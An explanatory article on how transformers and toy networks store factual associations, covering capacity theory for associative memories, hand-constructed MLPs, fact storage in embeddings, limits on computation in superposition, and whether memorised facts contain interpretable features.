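In nearly every setting, the network learned more facts when the team replaced attention with a sum of two embeddings, using a separate table for each position. Google DeepMind's team had reduced the start of the athlete circuit to the same kind of sum. With only this sum and a linear readout, the toy network learned 208 facts, about a fifth of the possible pairs. It couldn't learn more because, as with Michael Jordan and David Smith, adding the contributions of separate tokens can't produce arbitrary combinations.

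Differences in depth and training may explain why the importance of the MLP layer seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's result for models without one. Their models had several layers of attention, which is itself non-linear, and were trained on each fact many times. The toy network has only one layer, so removing the MLP takes away most or all of its non-linearity.

The table reflects what training can find as well as what a network can hold. Learned attention did worse than attention with fixed, uniform weights, although it can do everything that uniform attention can. A network with normalisation and ReLU but no residual connection or biases did almost as badly as one with no MLP layer. Training never got this version past 504 facts, but it returned all 672 correctly when a reader copied in the weights of a network trained without normalisation, so capacity wasn't the problem. The copied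 weights still work because normalisation here only multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, which can't change which label comes first.

The team then enlarged the networks by widening all the layers together. The number of facts a model stored grew approximately as the square of its width, with a fitted exponent of 1.97 when the required accuracy was 90 per cent. The number of parameters also grows as the square of the width, so the number of stored facts rises almost in proportion to the number of parameters, apart from a logarithmic factor due to larger models having more labels to choose from.

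### Writing the weights by hand

The challenge is to match a trained network without using gradient descent or any other general-purpose optimiser. Someone who understands how a network stores facts should be able to write down the weights.

In its own attempt, the team assigns each label a set of neurons, and labels can share neurons. The team chooses input weights that keep all of a label's neurons inactive whenever that label is correct, and that otherwise make neurons active as often as possible. Each label has negative output weights from its own neurons, so the correct label always scores exactly 0, and a wrong label scores less than 0 if at least one of its neurons is active.

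Take two neurons for "basketball", with Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan as the players. Each neuron adds up its weights for the two names and applies a ReLU:

| | Michael | Tim | Jordan | Duncan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |

For both players, the sums are 0 and neither neuron fires. Tim Jordan gives neuron 1 a sum of 2, and Michael Duncan does the same for neuron 2. With output weights of −2, "basketball" scores 0 for the real players and −4 for the swapped names. Neither neuron alone could separate the players from the swapped names, but each misses a different swapped name, so the two together can.

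A label that depends on only one neuron fails if the list contains such a swap, so most labels need several neurons. If there aren't enough neurons to give every label its own set, the sets must overlap.

The team compared this construction with fully trained networks and with a hybrid, in which it wrote the input weights by hand and trained the output weights:

| | 90% accuracy required | 100% accuracy required |
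|---|---|---|
| Hand-written weights | About 9.7 times fewer facts than trained networks | About 27 times fewer at one size, and the gap widens |
| Hand-written input weights, trained output weights | About 3.5 times fewer | About 3.5 times fewer |

At 90 per cent accuracy, the hand-written networks scale almost as efficiently as trained ones, with an exponent of 1.93. The hybrid does much better than a network with random input weights and trained output weights, so the rule for choosing the input weights helps, but it doesn't describe what training produces. Trained networks seem to identify a fact by which neurons are active, not by which are inactive. When a trained network had to store only as many facts as the hand-written one, its input weights clustered around a negative value, zero and a positive value, much like the −1, 0 and 1 of the construction. At full capacity, the clusters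 blurred together.

Other constructions have narrowed the gap. In the team's preliminary tests, a method by Dugan and colleagues beat both the hand-written weights and the hybrid but fell well short of the trained networks. Garcia and colleagues report a formula for setting the weights of a different kind of MLP, which brings it within a factor of 6 to 10 of trained ones on a similar task. One of the challenge's organisers has since said that AI agents found hand-written solutions about as good as the trained networks, but he was still checking them and had published no details.

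The random pairs are more informative about superposition than the athletes because the experimenter can give the network far more facts than neurons. The team's challenge networks always have fewer neurons than input tokens. With 32 tokens in each position, fewer than 32 neurons would have to handle a list of several hundred facts. A trained network that gets such a list right must use the same neurons for many facts, whatever method it learned. This does not establish that each fact counts as a feature.

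### Counting bits instead of facts

A special case of the challenge shows that the number of stored facts is not very informative by itself. If the network has one more neuron than there are possible tokens in each input position, the team can write weights that store every possible pair with perfect accuracy. With 32 tokens in each position, 33 neurons store 1,024 facts.

The construction gives each first token its own neuron. The first token "Michael" turns off all of these neurons except its own. The second token sets the remaining neuron's activation to the number of the correct label, such as 7 for "Jordan" if "Michael Jordan" has label 7. A 33rd neuron supplies a constant. If the first token's neuron has activation a, the network can score label k as 2ka − k², which is highest when k = a.

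This network holds 31 facts per neuron but has hardly any superposition in the usual sense, because each neuron represents one first token and only two neurons are active at a time. The facts are stored in the 1,024 weights from second tokens to neurons. The team doubts that training would ever produce this solution, but it shows that a network can store more facts than it has neurons without representing more features than neurons.

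Each neuron in Pythia 2.8B has 2,560 input weights and 2,560 output weights. By the same reasoning, at 2 bits per weight, these could hold about 10,000 bits. Labelling each of 1,500 athletes with one of three sports takes 1,500 × 1.585 ≈ 2,400 bits, less than a quarter of that. One of Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies takes 47.6 bits without the name, so one neuron's weights could hold about 215 of them, and a layer of 10,240 neurons could hold the attributes of about 2.2 million people.

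Facts can therefore outnumber neurons by a factor of hundreds simply because parameters outnumber neurons by a factor of thousands. This weakens the argument from Gurnee and colleagues' guess about GPT-3, because we would expect a large network to store facts about more people than it has neurons, however it arranges its features.

The athlete dataset, by contrast, is so small that it puts almost no pressure on the five lookup layers to share neurons. The 51,200 neurons in these layers have about 262 million weights, which can store roughly 520 million bits. The sport labels would take up about 1/220,000 of that capacity.

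Some of this arithmetic is rough. The figure of 2 bits per weight is an average over whole models, including attention and embeddings, after 1,000 exposures to each fact, and it may not hold for MLP weights in Pythia. Even at 1 bit per weight, though, a neuron's share would be about twice what is needed to store the labels.

The labels also leave out the information needed to recognise the athletes. If the model has to pick these 1,500 names out of 10 million possible ones, the usual formula for choosing a subset gives about 14 bits per name, or 21,000 bits in total. Adding the labels brings this to the share of two or three neurons, which is still a tiny part of the five layers.

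A more important limit is that the capacity belongs to many neurons working together, so a single neuron can't use its share of the bits as a memory on its own. It can't reliably pick out even two players, so it couldn't look up 1,500 athletes. Pooling five layers also assumes that extra depth works like extra width. *Memory 2* (2026), which analyses how many bits each parameter stores in a toy MLP, conjectures that it does, because residual connections make a transformer's layers act roughly in parallel when it memorises. That would justify the pooling, but the conjecture hasn't yet been tested on full language models.

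The layers also hold information besides the facts about athletes, and nobody has measured how many bits that other information takes up. The layers may be nearly full, in which case the pressure to share neurons would be strong.

Spare capacity wouldn't rule out sharing either, because training rewards correct answers and doesn't directly reward keeping the facts apart.

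## What theory says about storage capacity

Measurements of bits per parameter don't show how a network arranges its facts. Theorists instead start by choosing a way to set the weights, then prove how many facts the resulting network can return. Several of these designs store facts in superposition, and the best come close to the most efficient storage possible.

### One matrix, many facts

The simplest design is the linear associative memory, a single matrix that turns the input vector for a fact into the output vector for its answer. ROME treats the output matrix of an MLP layer as a memory of this kind. Let e_x be the input vector for athlete x and u_x the output vector for that athlete's answer. To give every athlete a different answer, take the title of each one's autobiography. The matrix adds up one outer product per fact:

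W = Σ_x u_x e_xᵀ

To look up athlete x, multiply e_x by W and compare the result with every output vector. Answer y gets the score

u_y · We_x = Σ_z (u_y · u_z)(e_z · e_x)

and the highest score wins.

Perpendicular input vectors would prevent interference, but a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them, which limits the memory to d facts. Random unit vectors allow more facts, but any two typically overlap by about 1/√d. In the score of the right answer, the fact being recalled contributes 1 × 1 = 1. Every other fact contributes the product of two small overlaps, about 1/d with a random sign. With N facts, these terms partly cancel and leave noise of about √N/d.

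For d = 64, the noise is 0.16 with 100 facts and 0.49 with 1,000. (A wrong answer's score also contains two terms with only one small overlap each. They raise its noise to 0.24 and 0.52 here but become negligible in large memories.)

These typical values understate the risk, because the right answer has to score higher than every wrong one. The largest of N normally distributed values is about √(2 ln N) times their typical size, or 3.0 times for 100 values and 3.7 times for 1,000. The strongest wrong answer therefore scores about 0.47 with 100 facts and 1.8 with 1,000. The right answer scores about 1, so the memory usually returns it with 100 facts but usually returns a wrong answer with 1,000.

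The highest score of any wrong answer stays below 1 as long as d² is greater than 2N ln N, so the number of facts, N, can grow almost as fast as d², the number of weights in the matrix. The logarithm appears because each new fact adds another answer that the correct answers to all the other facts must outscore.

Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024), in *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, proved that the sum of outer products achieves this growth apart from a power of the logarithm. Two teams found the exact limit in 2026. Giorlandino, Goldt and Maillard (2026), in *Factual recall in linear associative memories*, used methods from statistical physics to calculate that the best possible matrix can store p facts up to

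p ln p / d² = 1/2

Earlier work made the capacity limit tractable to calculate by giving each input its own independent set of wrong answers. Barnfield, Kim and colleagues (2026) then proved the same limit for the original problem, in which all inputs share one set of answers, in *Sharp Capacity Thresholds in Linear Associative Memory*.

The limit agrees with the rough calculation above, but the plain sum of outer products doesn't reach it, because the scores of its right answers also vary, by about √N/d around 1. With N facts, the lowest right score falls as far below 1 as the highest wrong score rises above 0. Keeping the lowest right score above the highest wrong one takes d² = 8N ln N, and Barnfield and colleagues prove that the plain sum works above this level. The best matrix avoids this loss of capacity by raising every right answer's score just above that of the strongest wrong answer.

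| Dimensions | Perpendicular inputs | Sum of outer products | Best matrix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 64 facts | about 110 | about 350 |
| 2,560 | 2,560 facts | about 73,000 | about 260,000 |

The last two columns use formulas derived for very large d, and real memories approach the predicted values slowly as d grows. In simulations by Giorlandino and colleagues, networks of moderate size stored more than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the figure of 350 to about 570.

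Identifying one of p answers takes log₂ p bits, so at the limit each weight stores about 0.72 bits. This is below the roughly 2 bits per parameter measured in trained transformers, but those models also had trainable embeddings and non-linear layers.

### What the limit assumes

The proof assumes that all input and output vectors are drawn independently at random, that no two facts share an answer, and that every correct answer must rank first. None of these assumptions fits the athlete task well.

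If the matrix only has to choose between three possible answers, such as three sports, only the differences between their scores matter. Two lists of d numbers determine these differences, however many weights the matrix has, so the capacity is proportional to d instead of d².

The theory also describes a lookup that starts from unrelated vectors, but in Pythia 2.8B, names that share a token start with overlapping vectors. To match the theory, the model would need a hashing stage that turns these into unrelated vectors before the lookup.

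A model may not need every right answer to come first, since later layers can refine a shortlist. Barnfield and colleagues also analysed memories that only have to rank the right answer near the top. By their formula, a matrix can place nearly all right answers in the top 10 per cent as long as N stays below about 0.25d². For d = 64, that is about 1,000 facts, nearly three times the 350 in the table.

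Each attention head also passes information through a space much smaller than the residual stream, which limits the rank of the head's matrix, or the number of independent directions it can carry. Giorlandino and colleagues calculate that halving the rank lowers the constant in their formula only from 0.50 to 0.46, and that a quarter of the full rank still gives 0.31. For the original problem, they prove that a matrix can store this many facts, but not that this is the maximum.

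### From a matrix to a transformer

An MLP can reduce interference by using its neurons to make the inputs less alike. Nichani and colleagues give each neuron i random input weights w_i and set its output vector to

v_i = (1/m) Σ_x u_x h(w_i · e_x)

where m is the number of neurons and h is a suitable polynomial. With enough neurons, the interference between two facts depends on a power of the overlap between their inputs. At d = 64, a typical overlap of 0.125 shrinks to 0.016 when squared and to 0.002 when cubed. The number of facts that such an MLP can store grows roughly as m × d, again in line with the number of weights.

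In this design, each neuron's output vector contains a term for every fact in the memory, and only the combined output of many neurons identifies the answer. If a trained model worked this way, ablating one neuron would slightly disturb every stored fact.

Nichani and colleagues then put the memory inside a one-layer transformer. Its input is a sequence containing one subject token and one relation token among irrelevant ones, and it must output the answer for that pair. With S subjects and R relations, there are S × R facts. The attention heads need a combined size of roughly S + R to pick out the two relevant tokens. Beyond that, the transformer can store the facts in either its attention weights or its MLP weights, as long as the part it uses has roughly S × R parameters.

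This agrees with the earlier finding that transformers without MLP layers can store almost as many bits per parameter. Attention and MLP layers could therefore both hold facts, so capacity alone doesn't show whether Qwen models store them in attention layers.

The theorem about MLP storage applies only if the MLP has at least about as many neurons as there are facts with the same answer. For 1,500 athletes divided evenly among three sports, that means at least about 500 neurons. The theorem therefore neither shows nor rules out that a small layer could look up many more basketball players than it has neurons.

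According to a later analysis of the construction, the number of parameters proven sufficient to store N facts is proportional to N times the twelfth power of log N. For 10,000 facts, the twelfth power of log N is about 370 billion. The construction needs far fewer parameters in practice, but the guarantee is of little use for networks of realistic size.

Whether training can find such solutions is a separate question. Vural, Bietti and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Recall with Transformers Beyond Orthogonal Embeddings*, analysed a similar one-layer transformer over its first few steps of gradient descent. Its embeddings are random vectors that overlap, and it has to find one marked token in a sequence and return that token's partner. The number of training examples it needs depends on the vocabulary size V, the sequence length L, the dimension d and the number of neurons m. When the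 random input weights of the MLP are the main source of noise, it needs at least about

V L² / (d √m)

examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving d while keeping the same neurons makes the embeddings overlap more and doubles this number. Doubling the sequence length quadruples it.

For short sequences, the network can combine the best possible storage with the smallest possible training set. For long ones, it needs more parameters or more data. Vural and colleagues also prove that any method that learns only from the gradients of the untrained network needs at least some of these extra parameters or data. Tightly packed facts are therefore harder to learn, and limited exposure and superposition can together affect recall curves. A small model may fail on a rare fact because it hasn't seen enough examples to learn an efficient arrangement.

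### MLPs that store facts by formula

Two papers with overlapping teams designed more efficient MLPs. Both use gated MLPs, which are now common in language models. Each neuron takes two readings of the input and multiplies them:

MLP(x) = B(σ(Gx) ⊙ Ax)

The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication. A neuron's row in G determines its gate value, and its row in A determines the value that the gate scales.

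The design by Dugan, Garcia and colleagues (2025), in *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers*, first turns the input into a short code for the answer and then expands the code into a full output vector. Setting the weights takes four steps:

1. For each answer, find the output vector that best separates it from the other answers.
2. Multiply these vectors by a random matrix to get a short code for each answer.
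3. Assign a group of neurons to each number in the code. Choose their gates at random, then solve for the weights in A that make the group produce the right number for every fact.
4. Use the same random matrix to expand the code again.

Gates make arbitrary lookups possible, as a small example shows. Each name has its own coordinate, and the input for Michael Jordan is 1 at "Michael" and −1 at "Jordan". One neuron's gate opens only when the "Michael" coordinate is positive. If the neuron's weight in A for "Jordan" is −0.7, it outputs 0.7 for Michael Jordan, and its weights for other surnames determine its outputs for other people named Michael. The 33-neuron solution to the random-pair task works in much the same way.

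With random gates, every neuron takes part in many facts. The equations are still easy to solve, because once the gates are fixed, the output depends linearly on A. N facts give N equations, and each neuron adds d unknowns, so N/d neurons are enough to produce one number of the code for almost any set of inputs. With a million facts and 2,560 dimensions, this is 391 neurons per number. Producing all 2,560 numbers of the output directly would take about a million neurons, or one per fact, while a code of 150 numbers would take about 59,000, or one for every 17 facts.

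The code can be short because a random projection preserves most comparisons between vectors. Its length grows with the logarithm of the number of answers, so to store N facts that each have their own answer, the whole MLP needs a number of parameters proportional to N log N. No design with a fixed number of bits per parameter can improve on that by more than a constant factor.

Answers whose vectors lie close together need longer codes. Outputting the correct answer's own vector can also give another answer a higher score. If "Paris" has the vector (1, 0) and "Rome" has (2, 0), an output of (1, 0) scores 1 for Paris and 2 for Rome. An output of (−1, 0) scores −1 for Paris and −2 for Rome, so Paris scores higher. Dugan and colleagues developed a measure of how well such vectors can be separated, and it predicted the size of the MLP needed for a list of facts with an R² above 0.97. It worked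 for both constructed and trained MLPs, so it seems to capture something about the task and not just about the design of the constructed ones.

Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*, use a simpler formula closer to the original associative memory. "Hebbian", after the psychologist Donald Hebb, refers to storing a link by adding up outer products. They choose A and G at random and leave out σ, so that each neuron multiplies two random readings of the input. If φ(x) is the resulting list of activations, the output matrix is

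B = Σ_x u_x φ(e_x)ᵀ

With many neurons, φ(e_x) · φ(e_z) is close to the square of e_x · e_z, so small overlaps between inputs become much smaller. The gap between the right answer and its strongest competitor is then at least about

1 − C √(F ln F / (md))

for F facts and some constant C. The 1 is the signal, and the other term is the interference. The gap stays positive if the number of weights grows in proportion to F ln F.

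The paper's title comes from another theorem, under which any MLP is equivalent to a Hebbian memory once its activations have been rescaled to remove their correlations. The theorem requires only that the examples vary enough to cover all the directions the activations can point in, and it treats whatever the MLP outputs on those examples as the stored values. An MLP with random weights also satisfies it, despite having learned no facts, which limits what we can learn from the theorem about trained models.

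### Constructed memories inside a transformer

Both teams tested whether a transformer can use such an MLP. They set the MLP's weights, froze them and placed the MLP in a one-layer transformer. They then trained the transformer on sequences in which a single key token appears among junk tokens and the model has to output the matching value.

A transformer could memorise the answers in its other weights instead of retrieving them from the MLP. To check for this, Dugan and colleagues replaced the MLP with one that stored different facts, without further training. The transformer then gave the new answers with more than 99 per cent accuracy, so it was reading the facts from the MLP.

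However, this needed four changes to the architecture. The team used the same embeddings for the transformer and the MLP, removed the residual connections, froze the normalisation before the MLP, and fixed the matrices that attention uses to copy information so that they left it unchanged. In this setup, which ordinary transformers don't have, attention could do little except deliver the key to the MLP.

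The team also found that the MLPs with the highest capacity were harder for the transformer to use, because small changes in the input changed their outputs sharply. Garcia and colleagues attribute this to the size of the gap between the right answer and its competitors. Attention never isolates the key perfectly, so junk tokens add noise to the MLP's input. A fact with a tiny gap is stored correctly but lost when the input is slightly wrong, so the usable capacity is lower than the number of facts the MLP returns for perfect inputs.

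Inside the transformer, the most efficient version of Garcia and colleagues' MLP needed at most three times as many parameters as a trained one. They also edited 10 per cent of the facts in a one-layer model, trained on synthetic sentences about books and authors, by swapping in a newly trained MLP. The edit scored 0.999 on a combined measure of success, paraphrasing and side effects, compared with 0.550 for the best existing editing method. Garcia and colleagues say their analysis doesn't yet cover the MLPs of pretrained language models.

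### Facts in the embeddings

All of these designs start from embeddings that carry no information about the answer. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) store the facts in the embeddings instead. Each subject's embedding is a superposition of attribute vectors, one per relation, and a small MLP only selects the attribute for the relation in the prompt.

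In their construction, Michael Jordan's embedding would have one block of numbers for his sport, another for his birthplace and so on. Each block contains a code for the answer. The relation token switches off the neurons that read the other blocks, and the MLP outputs the code that remains. For N subjects and R relations, this takes

d = 6R log N + 1

dimensions and an MLP whose width also grows as R log N. The MLP can be far smaller than the list of facts because it contains none of them.

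This doesn't reduce total storage, since the embedding table has N × d numbers. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, there are 65,536 facts. In the team's experiments, trained networks learned all of them with 128 dimensions, although the formula gives about 800 dimensions when using natural logarithms. With 128 dimensions, the table has about 524,000 numbers, so each number would hold about 1.3 bits if the table stored all the facts.

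The team trained one-layer transformers on random facts, with either trainable or frozen random embeddings. With frozen embeddings, learning the same 65,536 facts took at least 512 dimensions. For eight relations, the team also measured how the required dimension grows with the number of subjects:

| Embeddings | MLP width | Required dimension grows as |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Fixed at 64, or 4d | log N |
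| Frozen | Fixed at 64 | N |
| Frozen | 4d | √N |

The frozen results match the associative-memory theory's prediction. If capacity is proportional to m × d, then d must grow linearly with N when m is fixed, and as √N when m grows in proportion to d.

Several checks suggest that the networks with trainable embeddings learned the selection mechanism. A linear map for each relation could read the right attribute from the embeddings of subjects not used to fit it, whereas accuracy with frozen embeddings was at chance. Changing the part of a subject's vector that held one attribute changed the answer about that attribute and left answers about other attributes mostly unchanged.

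In the most direct check, the team froze the trained network, replaced all the facts with a new random list, and calculated new subject embeddings that encoded it. The MLP answered many of the new questions correctly without retraining, which it could not have done if it had stored the original facts in its own weights.

In networks that were too small, with 16 relations and 24 to 48 dimensions, 78 to 84 per cent of wrong answers were the right subject's attribute for a different relation, as if the model had given Jordan's birthplace when asked for his sport. Random errors would fit this pattern 0.37 per cent of the time. With frozen embeddings and similar accuracy, the share was much smaller, at 39 per cent in one comparison against 84 per cent with trained embeddings. Interference thus seems to occur between facts about the same person when embeddings are trained, and more often between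 unrelated facts when they are frozen.

The scheme scales poorly to questions with several steps. To answer "Who is the mother of the wife of x?" directly, the model would need either a separate block in the embedding of x for each possible chain of relations, which means 256 blocks for two steps and 16 relations, or a much wider MLP that stores the facts itself. If the model writes down the wife's name first, it can read the next answer from her embedding. This may be one reason why reasoning helps recall, but this explanation only covers questions that need an intermediate answer.

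The test on pretrained models is preliminary. Ravfogel and colleagues trained linear probes on five models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. The probes predicted the output vector for an attribute from the residual stream at the last token of the subject. They were scored by mean reciprocal rank, which is 1 when the right answer always comes first and 0.5 when it always comes second. At the best layer, the score averaged 0.69 for people and 0.44 for films. On a separate Wikipedia-based dataset, limited to facts the models knew, the probes ranked the right answer first 53 to 55 per cent of the time, compared with 14 to 18 per cent for always guessing the most common answer.

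These results fit the scheme but don't show that the models use it, as the team acknowledges. The probes worked best about 50 to 80 per cent of the way through each model and noticeably less well on the input embeddings. The model has to build the vector for "Michael Jordan" from separate tokens. The scheme could explain how later layers select one of his attributes from that vector, but not how the early MLP layers find the attributes.

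### Two networks that recognise eight athletes

The early step is easier to examine in a toy task. A network receives a first name and a surname, each with its own input, and must detect whether they form the name of one of eight famous athletes. No two athletes share a first name or a surname. Two hand-built networks solve the task in very different ways.

One uses six neurons. Give each athlete a different three-bit code, and assign two neurons to each bit, one for the value 0 and one for the value 1. A neuron computes ReLU(first + surname − 1), where each name contributes 1 if its code has the right value. The neuron therefore fires only if both names agree on that value. The output counts the active neurons and answers "famous" if there are more than 2.5:

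| Name | Codes of first name and surname | Active neurons | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peyton Manning | 101, 101 | 3 | Famous |
| Peyton Ruth | 101, 111 | 2 | Not famous |
| Babe Jordan | 111, 000 | 0 | Not famous |

Each neuron serves four athletes and makes mistakes on its own, but only a real pair activates three neurons. This is computation in superposition, although the saving is small with eight athletes and six neurons. But the number of neurons grows with the logarithm of the number of athletes, so 64 athletes need only 12 neurons.

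The other network needs two neurons. It gives each first name a different number and the matching surname the opposite number, such as 3 for "Michael" and −3 for "Jordan". One neuron computes ReLU(s) and the other ReLU(−s), where s is the sum of the two names' numbers. The numbers cancel for a real athlete, so neither neuron fires. Any other pair of names makes one neuron fire, and the network outputs "not famous".

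With enough numerical precision, two neurons can recognise any number of athletes this way, but this involves hardly any superposition because both neurons measure how badly the names mismatch. The network also discards the athlete's identity, so a later layer couldn't use its output to find the athlete's sport.

This method can fail when famous people share names. Suppose that Michael Jordan, Michael Smith and David Smith are all famous. For their sums to be zero, "David" must have the same number as "Michael", and "Jordan" the same number as "Smith". David Jordan's sum is then also zero, so the method classes him as famous even if he isn't.

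When researchers trained a six-neuron network on the eight athletes, it mixed the two methods. Some neurons contributed evidence for famous names, while others worked in pairs to detect mismatches. Even for this small task, knowing that superposition would work wasn't enough to predict what the network would learn.

### Limits on computation in superposition

For larger networks, Hänni, Mendel and colleagues (2024) proved in *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* that superposition can reduce the number of neurons a computation needs. When few of m features are active at once, a layer with about m^(2/3) neurons, ignoring logarithmic factors, can approximately compute the logical AND of every pair, even if the inputs are already in superposition. They also showed that a deep network with d neurons per layer can imitate a sparse logical circuit with about d^1.5 units per layer,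 using extra layers to remove accumulated errors.

Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that, for a broad class of tasks, a network that computes M features needs at least on the order of M log M parameters and √(M log M) neurons. A network with n neurons can therefore compute at most on the order of n²/log n features. They also gave a construction for chosen pairs of features that needs about √M log M neurons, which is close to the minimum.

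Adler and Shavit's limit applies to networks that can be set up for any of a huge number of different tasks, because their parameters must specify which task to perform. The first result, in which m^(2/3) neurons handle about m²/2 pairs, doesn't break this limit because computing every pair is one fixed task. The limit does apply to factual recall, since nothing about the names themselves determines which pairs belong to athletes or which sport each athlete plays.

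Representing M sparse features can take as few as about log M dimensions, but under their bound, the number of features a layer can compute grows at most roughly as the square of its number of neurons. The huge number of nearly perpendicular directions in Pythia's residual stream is therefore weak evidence of how many names its MLP layers can look up.

### Why capacity can't identify the mechanism

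The linear memory, the constructed MLPs and the geometric scheme all need roughly N log N parameters to store N facts with different answers. This is expected, because any efficient scheme has to store the same amount of information. A language model that stores facts at close to the best possible rate could therefore be using any of these schemes, or a mixture.

| Scheme | Where the facts are | What interferes |
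|---|---|---|
| Linear associative memory | One weight matrix | Different subjects with overlapping inputs |
| MLPs of Dugan and Garcia's teams | Weights of many neurons, each serving many facts | Different subjects with overlapping inputs or answers |
| Geometric recall | Embeddings of the subjects | Mainly different attributes of one subject |
| Two-neuron name detector | Numbers assigned to each name | Names whose numbers happen to cancel |

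Interventions can show whether an MLP stores facts in its weights or only selects them from the embeddings, and the pattern of errors gives further evidence. If the facts are in the weights, replacing the MLP changes which facts the model recalls. If the MLP only selects, the model can answer questions about new facts with the MLP frozen. So far, researchers have applied these interventions only to small transformers trained for the purpose, where they knew every fact and could choose the embeddings. In Pythia, several MLP layers produce the vector for an athlete, so an experimenter would first have to find out which of those layers store the facts and which only read them.

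## Whether a memorised fact has features to find

Even if experimenters knew exactly which layers of Pythia store an athlete's sport, they might not find any steps inside those layers that a person could understand. Google DeepMind's team came to suspect this after its hypotheses about the neurons failed. In the fourth post of its series, the team argues that we shouldn't expect meaningful intermediate steps when a task consists only of memorising. If the argument is right, the lookup may contain no features for researchers to find.

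### From memorisation to a lookup table

A task is pure memorisation if the examples a learner has seen don't help with new ones, except by showing how common each answer is.

The team then distinguishes microfeatures from macrofeatures. A microfeature, such as "is Michael Jordan", applies to only one example or a few closely related ones. A macrofeature is a property that many examples share, such as "the first name is George".

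In pure memorisation, no macrofeature of the input helps predict the answer. If athletes called George mostly played baseball, the name would help the model guess the sport of a George it had never seen, and the task wouldn't be pure memorisation. "Plays basketball" is also a macrofeature, but the model has it only after looking up the answer, so it doesn't count here.

This limits what the layers in between can represent. They can carry macrofeatures that don't determine the answer. For instance, Pythia's residual stream preserves the athlete's first name throughout the lookup, but this explains little about how the model finds the sport. Whatever does determine the answer must be a mixture of microfeatures.

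Two invented neurons show what such a mixture can look like. The network adds up their outputs and answers "basketball" if the total is above 3 and "baseball" otherwise:

| Athlete | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeBron James | 3 | 1 | 4 | Basketball |
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 4 | 4 | Basketball |
| George Brett | 2 | 0 | 2 | Baseball |
| Aaron Judge | 0 | 2 | 2 | Baseball |

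All four answers are right, although neither neuron separates the sports. Neuron 1 responds to Brett but not to Duncan, and neuron 2 responds more strongly to Judge than to James. The exact description of neuron 1 is

3 × (is LeBron James) + 2 × (is George Brett)

which only restates its column in the table. Someone could probably think of a trait that James and Brett share, but it wouldn't predict the neuron's output for a fifth athlete.

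On any finite list of inputs, every neuron is a lookup table like this, and the network adds the tables together. The same is true of a network that classifies images, but its neurons often have a more useful description. For example, a neuron might respond to images with a vertical edge on the left, and that description also predicts its response to new images. The team argues that the tables are the only description available for a purely memorised task.

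Interpretability researchers usually try to explain a network by finding a circuit, a graph of simple operations whose inputs and outputs mean something. The team concludes that pure lookup has no such circuit, unless the whole list of names and answers counts as one.

This conclusion is a little too strong, because the argument shows that memorisation doesn't require meaningful steps, but not that a network can't have them. "Is Michael Jordan" is only a microfeature, but it is easy to understand, and a network with one neuron per athlete would be easy to interpret even if the sports were random. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge this in the first post of the series, but they consider such a network very inefficient and see no strong reason for training to produce an interpretable solution.

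The team also trained toy networks with one or two MLP layers to memorise random labels for pairs of integers. Even with all the data, it found these networks no easier to interpret. The fourth post doesn't describe these experiments. The team told Lawrence Chan, a researcher who commented on the series, that it left them out because the results were uniformly negative. These results fit the argument, but it is hard to know how much weight to give unpublished experiments.

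Whether something is a microfeature also depends on what counts as an example. Michael Jordan is one example in a list of 1,500 athletes, but he presumably appears in many documents in Pythia's training text, where recognising him helps to predict many different words. Chan therefore calls "Michael Jordan" a macrofeature and thinks a large enough sparse autoencoder would probably find it. He is less sure about canary strings, which are unique sequences of characters that developers add to a dataset to check later whether a model was trained on it. A canary string has no internal structure, so reciting one is about as close as a language model gets to pure memorisation.

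### Facts that come with clues

The athlete task isn't quite pure memorisation, as the team accepts. The team describes a middle category, memorisation with rules of thumb, and gives English plurals as an example. Adding "s" works for most nouns, but a model has to memorise exceptions such as "children". For athletes, the rules of thumb come from clues in their names. Researchers can reasonably look for the macrofeatures behind such rules, but the exceptions still need pure lookup.

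These clues probably don't save much memorising. A linear probe on the summed name vectors gets only about 50 per cent of the sports right. Without any clues, each athlete's sport takes 1.58 bits to store. If the clues give the right sport a probability of 50 per cent for every athlete and the other two 25 per cent each, 1.5 bits are still needed, a saving of only about 5 per cent. If the clues determine the sport for a quarter of the athletes and give no information about the rest, accuracy is again 50 per cent, but the saving is 25 per cent. In both cases the model has to memorise most of the information, though a non-linear classifier might find more clues.

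Correlations between facts could further reduce the information a model has to store. In the researchers' illustration, each point in a plane has a random-looking colour and shape, but nearly all the blue points are circles and nearly all the red ones are crosses. Storing both properties together therefore takes less information than storing each separately. The same applies to an athlete's team and sport. Suppose there are 90 equally common teams, 30 in each sport. Storing the team takes 6.5 bits and storing the sport separately takes another 1.6, but a model that has stored the team can infer the sport without those extra bits.

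The researchers' argument excludes features that come after the lookup of the sport, but a model could look up the athlete's team first and get the sport from that. It would then have a meaningful intermediate state, such as "plays for the Chicago Bulls", on the way to "basketball". The test on nine facts about Michael Jordan is some evidence that Pythia doesn't work this way, since different facts depended on mostly different neurons.

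A reader of the posts conjectured that models may also use coincidences, as people do with mnemonics. For example, someone might remember that Tim Duncan played basketball because his surname sounds like "dunk". This link wouldn't help with any other athlete, so the task could still be pure memorisation, but a researcher who found the link would understand it.

### Organisation without meaning

A lookup could also have an understandable design even if its intermediate states mean nothing. The team's example is bagging, a method that combines many weak classifiers. Suppose that 101 neurons each vote for one of two sports, and that each is right for 60 per cent of athletes, with independent errors. The majority would be right about 98 per cent of the time. No single neuron would represent anything useful, but an experimenter who knew the design could explain why ablating one neuron hardly matters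 and predict how accuracy falls as more are removed.

Hand-built memories show that such designs are possible. The one by Dugan and colleagues takes only four steps to describe, although its codes for the answers have no meaning of their own. The small transformers of Ravfogel and colleagues have a meaningful step, in which the MLP selects the attribute requested in the prompt. This shows that a network trained on random facts can have an interpretable circuit around a lookup table, but it doesn't refute the argument, because the subjects' embeddings are still that table.

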